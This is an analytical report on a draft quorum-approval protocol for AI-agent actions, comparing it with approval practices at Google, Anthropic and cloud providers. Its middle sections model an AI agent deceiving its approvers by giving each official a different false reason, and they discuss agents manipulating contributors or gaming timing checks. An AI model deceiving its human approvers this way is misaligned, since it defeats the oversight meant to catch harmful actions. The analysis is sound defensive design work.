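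|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal only withholds one vote | 0.15% | 33% | under 0.001% |
| Two refusals block | 14% | 91% | 0.8% |
| One refusal blocks | 52% | 99% | 14% |

Letting two refusals block a request stops most dangerous requests and very few harmless ones if reviewers are alert, but no setting works well if they are inattentive. Waiting for all five votes takes longer than collecting two approvals, so this rule makes most sense for rare actions that can wait.

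### Proving the order of approval

Version 04 corrects a mistake in how the draft proved the order of approvals. The order matters if an inspector general is supposed to review a decision others have already made. In version 03, from July 2026, Schrock claimed that the signatures themselves proved the order and that nobody could "reorder, insert, or backdate" an approval.

In that version, each form contained the hash of the previous official's form. Because a form exists before anyone signs it, somebody could prepare all three in advance and have Okafor sign first and Rivera last, and the finished record would still appear to show the required order. In version 04, each form contains the hash of the previous official's completed approval, including the signature, which does not exist until that official has signed. An executor that requires proof of order must reject records made the old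 way.

The new method shows that Okafor's approval depended on Chen's, but it does not show when either of them signed or whether Okafor looked at Chen's decision. A 2-of-5 quorum that accepts approvals in any order never relied on the faulty method.

The mistake also shows the limits of testing. Version 03 came with three checking programs, written in different programming languages, that had to give the same result on every test case. All three implemented one team's design, so they could agree on every case even though the design was wrong. Schrock acknowledges that version 04 has no formal proof of its new method. Earlier formal work on the signatures covered only a fixed two-of-two quorum, so it does not establish that the general k-of-n rule is secure. According to the companion draft, a program by a separate author passed 164 test cases in July, but that was before version 04 existed.

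### Telling each approver something different

Three officials can all give valid signatures for different reasons. The agent might tell Rivera that the supplier is new and Chen that the agency has used it for years, and neither would notice unless they compared what it had told them. Schrock discusses this mainly as something a malicious orchestrator could do, but an agent that can message the officials separately could do it too.

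Suppose the agent has four plausible but false reasons for the payment. Each official has an independent 50% chance of seeing through any one of them, and the agent knows in advance who would see through which. If the agent has to give everyone the same reason, it needs one that fools them all, but if it can give them different reasons, each official only has to be fooled by at least one of the four.

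| Officials who must all approve | Same reason for everyone | A separate reason for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 68% | 88% |
| 3 | 41% | 82% |
| 5 | 12% | 72% |

*Chance that the agent can deceive everyone it needs.*

Adding officials helps a great deal if they all hear the same reason, but much less if the agent can tailor its reason to each one. The agency would therefore gain more from controlling what the agent can say to each official than from adding a fourth official.

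Schrock's companion draft offers a partial remedy. The form can include the agent's reason for asking, in at most 280 characters, and the wording must be identical on every form. Each signature covers the reason, so software can compare the forms and keep proof of any difference. The limit of about 50 words probably also makes the agent less persuasive than it would be in conversation.

The field is optional, and a mismatch between forms does not invalidate the signatures, so the agency would have to set its executor to reject mismatched forms. The rule covers only the form, so the agent could still give each official a different story by chat or email if it has access to those. The rule also does not help if the orchestrator falsifies the display, as the altered website did at Bybit. Schrock calls this the gravest risk and requires a second, independently controlled display for the most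 valuable actions.

### Showing the earlier decisions

Schrock also recommends that when a high-value policy uses a fixed order, each official should see the earlier officials' decisions, so that the signatures form "a chain of informed approvals rather than parallel ones". The draft contains no evidence that this helps. Showing earlier decisions could do harm, since Cymek's second inspectors searched less when they could see their partner's marks.

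Showing earlier decisions is also a weak defence against an agent that misleads officials one by one. If Chen learns that Rivera approved, Chen still does not know what the agent told Rivera. Showing Chen the explanation Rivera received, without Rivera's decision, would help more. Comparing the forms automatically is better still, because it reveals discrepancies without influencing anyone's judgement.

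A fixed order reveals some of this information anyway. If the policy requires proof of order, Chen's form must contain the hash of Rivera's completed approval, so Chen can tell from the request to sign that Rivera approved. If independent judgement matters more than the sequence, the agency could still require all three approvals but accept them in any order, ask everyone at once and hide the votes until the last one is in.

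The inspector general may be a reasonable exception, since the job includes examining how the others decided. Okafor could still assess the payment before looking at the other decisions, much as nurses do in a true independent check.

### Timing the reviewers

Schrock recommends guarding against rubber-stamping by recording when each official received, first opened and approved the request. The organisation could then discount an approval that came only seconds after the official opened the request. It should also monitor how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse.

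Unlike showing earlier decisions, this does not reduce the officials' independence as long as they cannot see each other's times. It would catch the most careless approvals, but time is a poor measure of attention. An official can open a request, answer some emails and then approve it unread. Another may look careless by signing within ten seconds of opening the form, after spending an hour on the supplier's records. The orchestrator also supplies the times, so Schrock advises treating them sceptically unless the operator has signed them, which makes later changes detectable.

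Refusal rates are even less informative for the rare decisions with serious consequences to which Schrock would limit quorums. If an engineer approves all four of a year's database deletions, the engineer may not have read them, or all four may have been sound. The companion draft also mentions drills, held with the approvers' consent, to test whether they notice a mismatch between what they see and what they sign. These drills test attention more directly than timing does, but they have the same drawbacks as other planted requests.

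### Collusion, coercion and false identities

Checking signatures cannot detect every failure. Schrock acknowledges that the draft cannot stop a full quorum of approvers from colluding, or someone from coercing them all at once, and forbids implementers from calling a quorum collusion-proof. The draft also cannot detect one person who has enrolled under two names with two devices. Preventing that depends on enrolment, and the companion draft requires the organisation itself to control the list of approvers. If the company running the orchestrator also maintains the list, somebody else must sign every new entry.

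In these cases, the signatures at least show whose keys approved the action, which Schrock presents as a deterrent and an aid to investigators. That may deter an official considering a bribe, but it is a weaker deterrent against an AI agent that deceives its approvers, because the signatures on the harmful payment belong to Rivera, Chen and Okafor. Unless the agency also keeps the agent's messages, the record will lead investigators to the people the agent misled.

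### Second approvers at Google and Anthropic

Large technology companies already require a second person for some staff actions. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes controls meant to stop employees from acting alone to access user data without authorisation, whether through malice, a compromised account or access granted by mistake. Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes a similar safeguard for customers, which lets an organisation choose which settings one administrator can change only with another's approval.

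Google's guidance on secure systems has more on why people approve requests they doubt than Schrock's drafts do. An engineer may feel unable to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or somebody standing at their desk. Google suggests letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. Google also warns that the system has little value unless people can say no. A signed refusal makes saying no harder in one respect, because it permanently records who refused whom.

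Google also points out that approvers with separate keys can still be compromised together. In a large organisation, they often use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who compromises one may be able to compromise them all. For very risky operations, Google suggests that the person making the request also confirm it on a specially secured phone. This protects against compromised workstations but not against a dishonest employee, so Google recommends requiring a second person's approval as well.

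Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it requires two people for access to its model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a justification and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In 2023, Anthropic had argued in *Frontier Model Security* that two-party control is necessary for advanced AI systems.

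| | EP-QUORUM | Google's guidance | Anthropic's model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the request | Typically an AI agent | An employee | An employee |
| What the approval covers | One exact action | Often broad access, preferably one narrow operation | Access for a limited time |
| Who must approve | A set number from a named list | Another person | Another person |
| Status | Draft with test software | Company guidance | In use |

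The most important difference for AI agents is that EP-QUORUM binds each approval to one action. At Anthropic, a second person approves access, which the employee can use for several actions before it expires. That may be acceptable for a known employee working at human speed, but an agent with an hour's access to a database could do a great deal that nobody had approved. Approving each action is safer for an agent, and it works best when the agent is offered only narrow operations, as Google advises, because approvers can judge those with more confidence.

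Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large, so it expects that low enough limits will eventually make them very difficult to steal before anyone notices. The limits would still protect the weights if the second person approved the wrong request.

Cloud providers have started to recommend approval rules for customers' agents too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval, possibly by several people, for payments and deletions. It also advises using fixed rules to classify requests, with an AI model's assessment as optional input, because an agent might otherwise get a dangerous request classed as low-risk. Microsoft (2026) includes quorums in its open-source toolkit for AI agents as a defence against agents that exploit people's trust. A sample policy in Microsoft's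 *Approval Workflows* requires human approval for transfers and forbids deletions.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose giving the decision to a much larger group. People affected by an agent contribute money for or against letting it run, and the outcome determines how much computing power it gets. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while one opponent who gives 36 counts for 36. Each contributor must therefore be a different person, which Chandra and colleagues assume another system will ensure. They restrict the design to agents whose effects are reversible, and say the central open problem is that an agent could manipulate the contributors. Contributors judge an agent partly by its past behaviour, which the agent can adjust to win their support.
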